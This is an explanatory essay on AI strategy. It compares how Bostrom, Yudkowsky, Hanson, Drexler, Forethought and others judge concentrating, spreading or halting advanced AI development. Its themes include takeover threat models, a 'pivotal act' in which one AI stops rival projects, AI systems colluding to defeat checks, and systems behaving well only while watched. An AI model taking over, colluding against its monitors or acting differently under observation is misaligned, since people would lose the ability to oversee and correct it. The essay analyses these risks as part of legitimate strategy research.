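# How AI strategy analyses reach opposite verdicts on concentrating or spreading advanced AI

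## What polarity means and how the analyses are compared

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and researchers should handle the arrival of AI systems that match or surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Much of it concerns the danger that such systems will end up with goals their makers did not intend and that people will lose control of them. Writers who share this fear have long disagreed about when the danger is smallest. Some say it is when one project builds the most capable AI, others when many projects stay roughly level, and others when nobody builds it until the science is better.

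People who argue for a single advanced AI project usually mean a national one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) draws on him and on Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this scenario is unacceptably dangerous. They want an internationally enforced halt, which would leave no frontier project at all.

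AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* favours several projects. The group, which forecasts AI development, recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan also involves "spreading power across more companies and countries". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists other options: tight regulation and licensing, early help for defenders, a joint global project, racing ahead while slowing opponents, and preventing superintelligence until humanity is ready. The list includes two kinds of single project, a joint global one meant to end the race and a national one meant to win it.

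Authors who are more worried about AI do not consistently want fewer projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both for a US national project and for the present arrangement, in which private companies compete with little government intervention. Going from many projects to one lowers their rating for misuse from high to low, but raises their ratings for war and for the lock-in of a bad regime from middling to high.

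*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from much more optimistic premises but similarly concludes that merging the western projects would not do much to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Forethought guesses that a merger would do net harm because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this guess is very uncertain. The two analyses agree that the number of projects matters little for misalignment, yet one recommends no projects and the other leans towards several.

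### Counting the actors

The term "polarity" comes from international relations. In its most basic sense, it means the number of great powers, according to the Munich Security Conference. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five. Writers on AI tend to drop the bipolar category and count something other than great powers. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if more than one does. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* page defines a multipolar scenario more loosely, as any in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition covers the world as it is now.

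Polarity can be counted at four levels, and much confusion comes from leaving the level unstated.

The most basic level of polarity is the number of AI systems that have comparable power and pursue their own goals. Ten thousand copies of one model might count as ten thousand actors or one, depending on whether they work towards the same end. The second level is developers, the companies or government projects that train frontier models. Forethought's question about a single western project is about this level. The third is states, the level that matters to anyone worried about a race between the US and China. The fourth is users, the people and firms who can direct capable AI to their own purposes. A few developers can serve many users, but a monopolist can also keep its best systems to itself.

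An arrangement can be unipolar at one of these levels and multipolar at another. Forethought sketches a central project with deliberately limited powers. It would do only the initial large-scale training and the safety testing, and would have to share models close to the state of the art with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. If the US adopted this design while China kept its own programme, there would be one western developer, two leading states and millions of users. That world could correctly be called "centralised" or "decentralised", depending on the level being described.

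The mismatch can also run the other way, with many rival companies producing a single actor. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic whose people have goals of their own. Bostrom also allowed a singleton to form through convergence, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. On that definition, AI systems built by rival companies could form a singleton if they all converged on the same goals.

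Polarity at one level can also turn into polarity at another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, given a large enough burst of AI-driven progress, the first project to build human-level AI becomes a de facto world government. A monopoly among developers would then become a monopoly among states. *AI 2040* describes a less extreme case that combines spread and concentration. Its plan lets several companies in several countries reach the frontier and sets up no single global regulator, but it concentrates authority over the pace of development by starting from a deal between two governments about how fast anyone may go.

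### The other terms

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, whereas in misuse the system does what a malicious person asks. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems permanently take control from humans, with or without killing them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it.

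Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years. The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI systems might take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead define takeoff as ending once an AI is acting autonomously and can carry out an attack or a defence, which may happen well before superintelligence.

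A project's lead is how many months or years it is ahead of the next project, and its importance depends on how long takeoff lasts. If the lead is four months and takeoff lasts two, the first project has superintelligence before its rival begins takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, the same lead matters little. A large enough lead gives a decisive strategic advantage, which Barnett and Scher define as a position in which one actor could achieve world domination and nobody could effectively challenge it.

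Takeoff speed and concentration are separate variables, though people often associate fast takeoff with concentration. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds its scenarios on this distinction, with progress either fast or gradual and development either dominated by one actor or split among several competitors.

### Two effects that pull apart

Polarity bears on misalignment in two ways. It may change the probability that somebody builds a dangerously misaligned system, and it may change how much harm follows. If a disaster of this kind requires a failure first, then

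P(disaster) = P(failure) × P(disaster given failure).

Competition affects the first factor when it pushes developers to cut safety work. The number of projects also affects it, since each project is another chance to fail. The second factor depends on who can respond. Bostrom pointed out that when a single state goes wrong, other states can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, but under a bad singleton there would be no other states to do this. Similarly, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that if only one superintelligence in ten were aligned, a large population of them would still include some on humanity's side, whereas a lone one would probably not be.

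A small change in one assumption can reverse the verdict, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a single project with no competitors has a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system, and that such a system, with no equal to contain it, causes disaster 90% of the time. The total risk is 18%. Suppose that among several competing projects the chance of at least one misaligned system is 50%, but the others contain it often enough that disaster follows only 30% of the time. The total risk is then 15%, so spreading the technology looks better. If disaster instead follows 40% of the time, the total is 20% and concentration looks better, even though the estimated chances of misalignment have not changed.

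The formula leaves out the possibility that several powerful AIs might fight one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could end up as collateral damage in such a conflict even if many of the AIs were aligned. The formula also leaves out coups, wars between states and terrorism, and some verdicts depend mostly on those risks.

### Six parameters

The disagreements come down, for the most part, to six assumptions.

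1. Takeoff speed and lead. Barnett and Scher expect AI to go from around human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and perhaps much faster. In *AI 2040* the speed is partly a policy choice, because governments prohibit the fastest route.

2. Whether one misaligned system is enough for disaster. This turns largely on the offence-defence balance, that is, how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing it. Barnett and Scher think that defences will often fail, particularly against biological weapons, and this makes them much less hopeful about a stable multipolar world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a critical mass of aligned systems could be enough to protect humanity.

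3. Alignment difficulty. Forethought puts the probability of doom from misalignment below 10%. Barnett and Scher call takeover the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*, said in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the problem is probably solvable with enough time, but that under current race conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on us.

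4. The effect of competition on safety work. The familiar worry is race dynamics, the pressure to cut safety work in order to stay ahead. Forethought adds that rivals also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research and to sell safer products, to the extent that customers can tell the difference.

5. The trustworthiness of the leader. Somebody who expects to control a superintelligence cares a great deal about who builds it first. To Barnett and Scher it hardly matters whether China or the US wins, since a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whoever made it. Forethought worries about a leader whose AI obeys it perfectly, because a small group could use such a system to seize power.

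6. The feasibility of agreements. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give their plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. The game-theoretic paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the matter depend on what states believe: a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once it judges the cost of losing control to be greater than the benefit of winning.

### Finding the deciding assumption

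An analysis's deciding assumption is the one assumption that, if changed while the others stay fixed, reverses its recommendation. A critic can look for it by listing the value the author gives each parameter, changing one, and following the author's own reasoning through again. If the critic substitutes their own reasoning, the exercise shows only that people with different theories reach different conclusions.

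In *The Polarity Problem*, for example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one, but they concede that betting on one would be safer under some estimates of the probability of persistent conflict. If that probability is high enough, their argument supports a unipolar outcome even with their 10% chance of alignment unchanged. They tell readers who think unipolarity is safer to reverse each of their recommendations.

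Forethought's verdict is harder to reverse. Raising its estimate of misalignment risk from under 10% to, say, 50% does not clearly produce a case for merging the western projects, although Forethought lists the low estimate among the ways it could be wrong. Forethought also believes that China would respond to a merger by speeding up, so merging would barely reduce the risk of takeover even if misalignment were more likely. Reversing the verdict may require changing the belief about China as well as the risk estimate.

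Sometimes analyses reach opposite verdicts from the same assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that might motivate a US race to superintelligence: that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. They conclude from these that the race would raise the risk of great-power war, loss of control of AI and damage to liberal democracy. Because they disagree with supporters of a race about what follows from the shared assumptions, comparing the two positions requires checking the reasoning rather than changing an assumed value.

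The parameters also partly depend on each other. For example, a fast takeoff leaves diplomats less time to reach an agreement, so it is slightly artificial to speed up the takeoff while holding the feasibility of an agreement fixed. The test is still useful because it shows which assumption an argument depends on.

The main texts are also different kinds of work. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a forecast rather than a proposal. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether advanced AI has to be a single agent. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how a world of many AI systems could go wrong without any one of them taking over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes states holding back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

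| Author | Text and date | Actors counted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | *What is a Singleton?*, 2005 | Top-level agencies of any kind | One is more likely than not; it could be good or bad |
| Drexler | *Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019 | AI systems | Many bounded services can replace a single agent |
| Critch | *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, 2021 | AI systems and companies | Having many does not remove the danger |
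| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | *The Polarity Problem*, undated draft | AI systems | Several, tentatively |
| Aschenbrenner | *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | States and projects | One, led by the US |
| Forethought | *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, 2024 | Western projects | Probably several, with great uncertainty |
| Katzke and Futerman | *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024 | States | Against a US race |
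| Hendrycks and colleagues | *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | States | Several, each deterring the others |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | *AI 2027*, 2025 | Projects and states | Forecast: extinction or irreversible concentration of power |
| Barnett and Scher | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025 | Projects and states | No frontier project until it is safe to resume |
| Larsen, Kokotajlo and colleagues | *AI 2040*, 2026 | Companies and states | Several, under a verified slowdown |

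## The argument that a single power will emerge

*What is a Singleton?*, the oldest text in this debate, is mainly a forecast. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and some of his reasons had nothing to do with AI. One was that people have organised themselves on an ever larger scale, from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states and multinational bodies. If that trend continues far enough, it ends in one organisation. A catastrophe could speed this up, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. He expected that surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to build, and that cryptography might make it harder.

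Bostrom also mentioned a faster route, which writers on AI strategy took up. In it, one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses that lead to stop anyone else from catching up. He worked this route out in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### From a lead to a singleton

The argument starts with an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Bostrom models the speed of progress as the effort and skill that go into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

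rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

While humans do the research, optimisation power grows slowly. Once the system does the research itself, every gain in its ability adds to optimisation power, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as quickly.

Next, the takeoff must end before the leader's lead runs out. Bostrom expected a gap of a few months to a few years between projects, so a takeoff of days or weeks would probably produce a single winner. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, a project that reached strong superintelligence months ahead of its nearest rival might have enough time to deal with every potential competitor.

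Such a project would hold a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's tentative restatement of the argument, from January 2026, lists what the project might do with that advantage: automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and keep others from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force.

The last step is that whoever has the advantage chooses to use it. The US had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use it to stop the Soviet bomb, which seems to count against this step. Bostrom replies in the book that human governments hesitate for reasons such as risk aversion, confusion about the consequences and disagreement among the people in charge, and that these might not restrain a superintelligent agent. This reply works best if the AI itself makes the decision, because people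 who still controlled the AI would still have their scruples and disagreements. Forethought also notes that a project could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models.

Forethought adds that the leader's power depends on how fast the explosion goes, how long it lasts and how far the project can get without outside help. It considers a private company the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and take it over. Even a large lead in software may not be enough, because other states could threaten war, or withhold components for making chips, unless the leading country shared its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system).

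If the chain does hold, the number of winners is not really a policy choice. A government could support five companies instead of one and still end up with a single superintelligence, perhaps built by a different company. A plan to keep the world safe by having many superintelligences check one another would therefore fail. With no equal to contain a misaligned system, the probability of disaster given a failure would be close to 1, and the total risk would be roughly the chance that the first system is misaligned. Competition would still matter, because hurried developers might do worse alignment work.

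### Why anyone would want a singleton

Bostrom treated the question of whether a singleton will emerge separately from whether one would be desirable. He thought a good type of singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve, such as arms races and a race to colonise space. In a model of the colonisation race by the economist Robin Hanson, competing colonists burn up the resources they are racing for. Bostrom also worried that one state or small group might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else. A singleton set up beforehand could prevent this and share the benefits more evenly.

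That last benefit depends on people planning and agreeing on the singleton, whereas an intelligence explosion might produce one through a sudden grab for power by whoever has the best technology. Bostrom wants a singleton to prevent such a grab, but he acknowledged that it is also one of the likeliest ways for a singleton to form.

Bostrom saw other dangers besides the lack of outside societies to correct a bad singleton. With good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton could put down every internal challenge and last forever. Some kinds would add costly layers of bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force while opponents still had significant power could itself be disastrous. He suggested that a good singleton could limit the damage by keeping a variety of societies within it, but a bad one would have little reason to do so.

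Bostrom made a more specific case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing very harmful things, no authority can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

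To show how this could happen, Bostrom imagines that making an atomic bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. A few people in every million would want to use one, and they would destroy cities until the state could watch everybody closely enough to stop them. Another kind of vulnerability comes from governments. If a new weapon made it safe to strike first, states might attack out of fear of one another, and perfect policing at home would not stop them. Bostrom includes AI among the technologies that might create this problem.

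One of his examples closely resembles an AI race. Suppose that physicists in the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. Everyone would have been better off waiting, but the Americans might well have gone ahead because they feared that a 1% risk would not deter Hitler.

Bostrom argues that much better policing and stronger global governance would together protect against most such vulnerabilities. He estimates that fitting everyone with a device that recorded them continuously would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He also thinks it risky to wait for a clear threat before building these capacities, because decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited nuclear disarmament.

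However, the paper does not recommend world government. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says almost nothing about the drawbacks, though he does warn that a world government would be a "single point of failure". The hypothesis supports a singleton roughly in proportion to its probability of being true, and other reasons could outweigh that support. The argument also calls for less centralisation than people sometimes assume. The governing authority would need the power to prevent great-power wars and regulate the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave most other matters to states. Treaties might provide this power, or in theory a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency might do so.

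### One aligned system stops the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who was warning about superintelligence by 2001, made the argument more urgent because he thought a takeoff could last days or even hours. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of the idea, he coined the term "pivotal act" for the use of an aligned AI to halt all competing and potentially unsafe AI projects.

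The reasoning is that building one aligned superintelligence does not make the next project safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first superintelligence is aligned and does not interfere with other developers. Ten more projects then build their own, each with an independent 10% chance of misalignment. The probability that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a single misaligned one could destroy the world, the first success would only have postponed the disaster, so the aligned system has to stop the other projects.

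Bostrom describes what might follow from a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky treats using that advantage once as part of the plan, and holds that alignment work that produces a safe but weak system does not solve the problem. The argument depends on the premise that aligned systems could not defend against a misaligned one once it existed. If they could, the first aligned system might instead help everyone else protect themselves.

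The plan is also dangerous because it needs an AI able to override every other developer and government, and misalignment would be worst in such a system. Forethought warns that governments that expect a rival's project to become a world government might steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch military strikes to prevent it.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson disputed the premise about leads in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a reader who followed the debate at the time recalls that Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries.

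Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do any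 better.

Yudkowsky replied that the right comparison was with events such as the arrival of human brains, after which one species took over the world. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, and that this explained why brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. The reply exposes a weakness in Hanson's analogy, since Engelbart's tools helped human researchers but did not replace them. But Yudkowsky's examples are few, and human brains evolved without well-informed rivals a few months behind.

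The debate also produced a list of factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead. The gap grows when past wins bring more resources, or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when firms rely on one another for inputs, share standards or cannot keep secrets. Hanson thought farming and industry spread power more evenly than the origin of life did mainly because information by then leaked much more easily, and he took this as a good sign for the future.

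Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on the list and added some of his own, so he and Hanson disagreed mostly about which would dominate. Whether a single power emerges is also partly a matter of choice, because governments can influence some of the factors, such as antitrust enforcement and legal barriers to sharing. Hanson advised anyone who feared a single dominant winner to promote whatever narrows the gap. Yudkowsky pointed out, though, that an AI more powerful than everyone else would not necessarily be hostile, and might not want to kill people or order them around.

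### Bostrom on who should own AGI

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which suggests that one or more companies should develop AGI under government safety rules, with shares open to investors worldwide, including the governments of rival states. Foreigners who own part of the leading project have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, and governments would find it harder to seize a company with powerful shareholders. Hanson had similarly noted in 2008 that firms with large stakes in one another may mind less if another firm wins.

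Bostrom compares this model with a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete concentration, he puts the national project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the figure for the national project assumes that all Americans would have an equal say.

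In discussing AGI companies, Nick Bostrom, who wrote *What is a Singleton?*, takes no position on whether one is better than several. If AGI is just another general-purpose technology, he writes, competition is good for the usual reasons. If it brings a serious risk of misaligned superintelligence, the leading developer may need to pause at a critical point to test safeguards, which is hard to do when a less careful rival is close behind. In that case, a government could license only one company, force a merger, or use its influence over the chip supply to hold others back.

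Bostrom says he does not hold the proposal with great conviction and describes it as "basically the status quo". It is meant for the period before full superintelligence. He has since argued, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that from the standpoint of people now alive it is often best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, even if the probability of catastrophe is high. Such a pause is easiest for a developer with no close competitor, so the question of how many developers there should be remains open.

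### If the gap is shorter than the takeoff

Bostrom's original reason for expecting a single winner, and the main support for that prediction, was that the race would be over before anyone else had properly started. That reason no longer applies if takeoff lasts a year and the second project is four months behind, because the second project would start its own takeoff eight months before the first finished. The leader might still win. If each project doubles its capability every month, the leader stays 16 times ahead, and nobody knows whether that is enough to dominate the world. The follower could shrink the gap by copying, while the leader could widen it by buying up chips and talent. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses historical cases to argue that gradual progress can produce a dominant power.

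His broader forecast is less affected. A singleton could still form through converging values, agreement after a catastrophe or the slow growth of international institutions, none of which requires a fast takeoff. These processes are slower and more political, and people could steer or resist them.

The case for wanting a single power depends much less on how far the leading AI developer is ahead of its rivals. The vulnerable-world argument requires only a dangerous technology and a world unable to control it, so it applies even in a close race. It supports a single authority over the most dangerous activities, and that authority could regulate a dozen AI companies.

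Bostrom's reason for wanting a single developer becomes stronger as the gap between the leader and its rivals shrinks, because the leader has less room to pause. But in a close race, somebody would have to create the monopoly deliberately, by merging or suppressing rivals. His own warning about imposing a singleton on opponents with real power would apply to an attempt to do this across borders.

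Yudkowsky's argument is weakened the most. If alignment is hard and one failure is fatal, stopping later unaligned systems remains just as urgent, but an aligned AI with near-equal rivals may no longer be able to do it alone. Governments would then have to do it, by agreement or by force, which brings the argument close to the internationally enforced halt that Barnett and Scher propose.

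## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The case for a single winner treats superintelligence as an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve its own goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky considered what such an agent would do with a lead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone needs to build one. He noted that AI mostly reaches people as services, such as translation or speech recognition, and argued that this pattern could continue all the way to superintelligence as developers automate more tasks.

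Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services, a collection of services that would cover practically every task, including developing new services. If somebody needed a system that designs bridges and none existed, development services would build and test one. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence, but no single system would need it. Some customers will want agents, such as self-driving cars, and these would be one product among many.

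Drexler's favourite example of a safe but very capable service is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends once it has translated the text. Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn as they work, but a developer can train an AI system, freeze it and release the frozen version, which can be extremely competent without being able to change itself.

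### Progress without a self-improving agent

Drexler accepts that AI could cause an intelligence explosion. If AI can automate any human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can automate AI research. This argument does not require any system to rewrite itself. His example of engineering design, applied here to aircraft, shows how a chain of services could do the work:

1. A research service searches for better training algorithms and tests them on standard problems.
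2. A development service combines the best algorithm with existing components, such as a physics simulator, and trains a system to design aircraft.
3. The design system discusses requirements with human engineers, turns them into specifications, and then generates, simulates and scores possible designs.
4. The engineers choose a design. Other services monitor how the aircraft performs and send the results to the development service, which uses them to improve the design system.

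The first step can become explosive because the research service can also use the better algorithm to build its own successor, which finds the next improvement sooner. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the previous one, any number of rounds would fit into two years. Real research would run into limits such as training time, but services could in principle produce a fast takeoff. Every system in the chain is a fixed product, and none has the job of improving itself or steering the world towards some outcome.

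Drexler thinks people could supervise this process without slowing it down if they set objectives and monitored results instead of taking part in every round. The algorithms and tools from basic research affect the world only when somebody builds an application with them, and he wants people closely involved at that stage. If a round took an hour, though, the human monitors would have to rely on summaries written by other AI services, and the quality of those summaries would limit their oversight.

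### Who commands the services and how they fit together

In a world of comprehensive AI services, the danger depends little on how many AI systems have comparable power and more on who can command them. There might be millions of systems, most doing one bounded job and then stopping. Such services do not need unlimited money or influence, but Drexler notes that the human organisations using them may pursue both. He thinks the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable, which leaves the problem of how people might use them.

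How people combine the services also matters. Drexler would have some systems propose plans while others, built separately, compete to find faults in them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that enough superintelligences will be aligned to protect humanity from the rest. Drexler's safeguard does not need any particular system to be aligned, but it depends on systems with opposing jobs not colluding. He argues that deceptive collusion would require unusual and fragile conditions, which designers can disrupt by making the systems different from one another. This argument is less convincing if most services are adapted from the same model, because the systems checking a plan may then share the faults of the system that proposed it.

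### What follows for concentration and diffusion

Drexler says his model is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and he recommends neither. He does identify pressures towards concentration. One is that similar machines can pool their experience, so N of them gather a given amount N times faster than one would and split the cost of training N ways. A company with a million self-driving cars therefore gathers experience about a thousand times faster than a rival with a thousand. Another is that a company with private, rapidly improving research tools could pull far ahead of its competitors.

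If one company did pull ahead, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if no one had built a superintelligent agent. Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", abilities far beyond today's, from Bostrom's "superpowers", abilities that greatly exceed those of the rest of the world combined. Everyone could have supercapabilities, but at most one actor can have a particular superpower at a time. Under concentration, whoever ran the leading project would have the superpowers. They could still run many AI systems that checked one another, but they could also switch those checks off. The danger would be close to the one that worries Forethought, in which a small group uses obedient AI to seize power.

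Diffusion reduces that danger but lets more people use the services to build a dangerous agent. If each person with unrestricted access has an independent 0.1% chance of building one, the chance that at least one of ten people does so is about 1%. With a thousand people it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with ten thousand it is nearly 100%. The total risk is then roughly the probability that a dangerous agent, once built, causes a disaster, which depends almost entirely on the defences.

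Restricting access may also be difficult. Drexler estimates that a machine performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second probably has at least ten times the basic capacity of a human brain, and he thinks such hardware is already affordable. Training costs much more, but a developer can spread that cost over any number of copies. A few companies might therefore train the systems while millions of people ran them.

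Arrangements between these extremes are also possible. Drexler suggests dividing complementary capabilities among organisations so that they depend on one another and can see into one another's work. Governments could also restrict services that build dangerous agents while leaving translation and aircraft design open to everyone. It is harder to make separate decisions about each kind of service if one general agent has all the capabilities.

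### Why people might build agents anyway

An agent that does not wait for approval may be more useful. Drexler replies that customers pay for results, and that an agent able to design aircraft would need internal equivalents of all the services in the chain above. Combining them in one system hides the complexity without reducing it, and makes the parts harder to test.

Drexler concedes that people will hand tactical decisions to AI systems when speed matters, as they already do in missile guidance and high-speed trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different because they allow more time. He also argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options, so even a leader in a hurry could choose among them by instinct.

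This leaves out a lot of work that is neither split-second nor strategic. A software project involves thousands of small decisions, and a company that has a person approve each one may lose to a competitor that does not. Large language models also weakened Drexler's argument about complexity, because a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He later accepted that they weakened it significantly, though not decisively. He added that a general model is easy to adapt to narrow roles, so general ability does not have to lead to general agents.

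Somebody could also assemble an agent from bounded services. Drexler admits that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He calls for more research on this and expects developers to notice problems early, because small failures usually come before large ones. That expectation is reasonable for faults that show up in testing, but much less reasonable for a system that behaves well only while its developers are watching.

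Finally, some people will build agents on purpose, out of curiosity, ambition or malice. This doesn't refute Drexler, who thinks people will probably build self-improving general agents unless somebody actively prevents it, because services that can build almost anything can build those too. He later went further, saying that in the world he describes, dangerous superintelligent agents might be fairly easy to create and might be impossible to prevent.

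### Preparing for agents

Drexler argues that a superintelligent agent would appear after people had superintelligent services and had used them to prepare. In the usual story, the agent appears in a world where nobody else has anything comparable. To prepare, AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulations that favoured the attackers, until the defenders won by a wide margin. Security services would then put these defences in place before hostile agents existed, watch what untrusted groups could physically do, and intervene when necessary.

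Drexler expects the defenders to win because they would start earlier and have far more resources. But a security service with overwhelming resources and worldwide surveillance would itself concentrate power, much like the authority that Bostrom wants for the most dangerous technologies. Drexler calls for an impartial service but does not settle who would run it, and he acknowledges that his sketch raises more questions than it answers. Several states might run it jointly, but if the defences are to cover the whole world, his model still combines widely available AI with tightly coordinated security.

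Drexler prefers his proposal to having one aligned agent take control and optimise the future. He argues that nobody could define human values in a way that everyone accepted, that people would not trust such a system, and that powerful states would try to stop it before it took control. His proposal could also meet resistance from states, since a government may not believe that a rival's security system is purely defensive.

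### The later framework

Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* draws together 27 articles he published over two years. It starts from the idea that intelligence is a resource, and that more of it makes it possible to design, produce and deploy complex systems on a much larger scale. He models the safe use of this resource on how people organise large projects such as a Moon landing. Planners propose options, decision-makers choose between them, and separate teams carry out limited tasks within a budget while others monitor the results. AI systems could fill most of these roles, with people making the main choices. A system whose task is to finish a job on time and cheaply has no reason to gather unlimited resources.

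The essay discusses rivalry between states much more than the 2019 report does. Drexler argues that if AI could make the world's resources a thousand times larger, getting the biggest share would matter less than ensuring that the growth happens. He assumes that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value.

Suppose two rivals each hold half of today's resources. If they share a thousandfold expansion equally, each gains ln(1000), or about 6.9 units of value. One that ended up with 90% would gain ln(1800), or about 7.5. If the loser of a race stayed at its present level, racing would be better than sharing only for a country with more than a 92% chance of winning (6.9 divided by 7.5). If losing meant destruction, it would need an even higher chance. Drexler also thinks no country can justifiably be confident of winning, because it cannot know how fast algorithms will improve or what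 its rivals have developed in secret.

A government that cares mainly about being stronger than its rivals would far prefer a 90% share against their 10% to an even split, however large the total is. Drexler says that abundance does not provide security, and that states would also need ways to check what others are doing without exposing every secret, and defences good enough to make attacking pointless. He suggests that analysts could work out such a plan while their governments are still racing, so that it is ready if leaders change their minds. He therefore leans towards a world with several powerful states, provided that defence can be made to dominate.

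### The agents of 2025 and 2026

In the same essay, Drexler claims that AI development has moved in the direction he described. He says that systems with many components have become dominant and that so-called agentic workflows organise work on particular tasks without autonomously pursuing goals. In support, he quotes a February 2024 observation by Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly come from such compound systems. The observation predates the sale of agents that could work for long periods with little supervision, so it is not evidence of how well his model fits those products.

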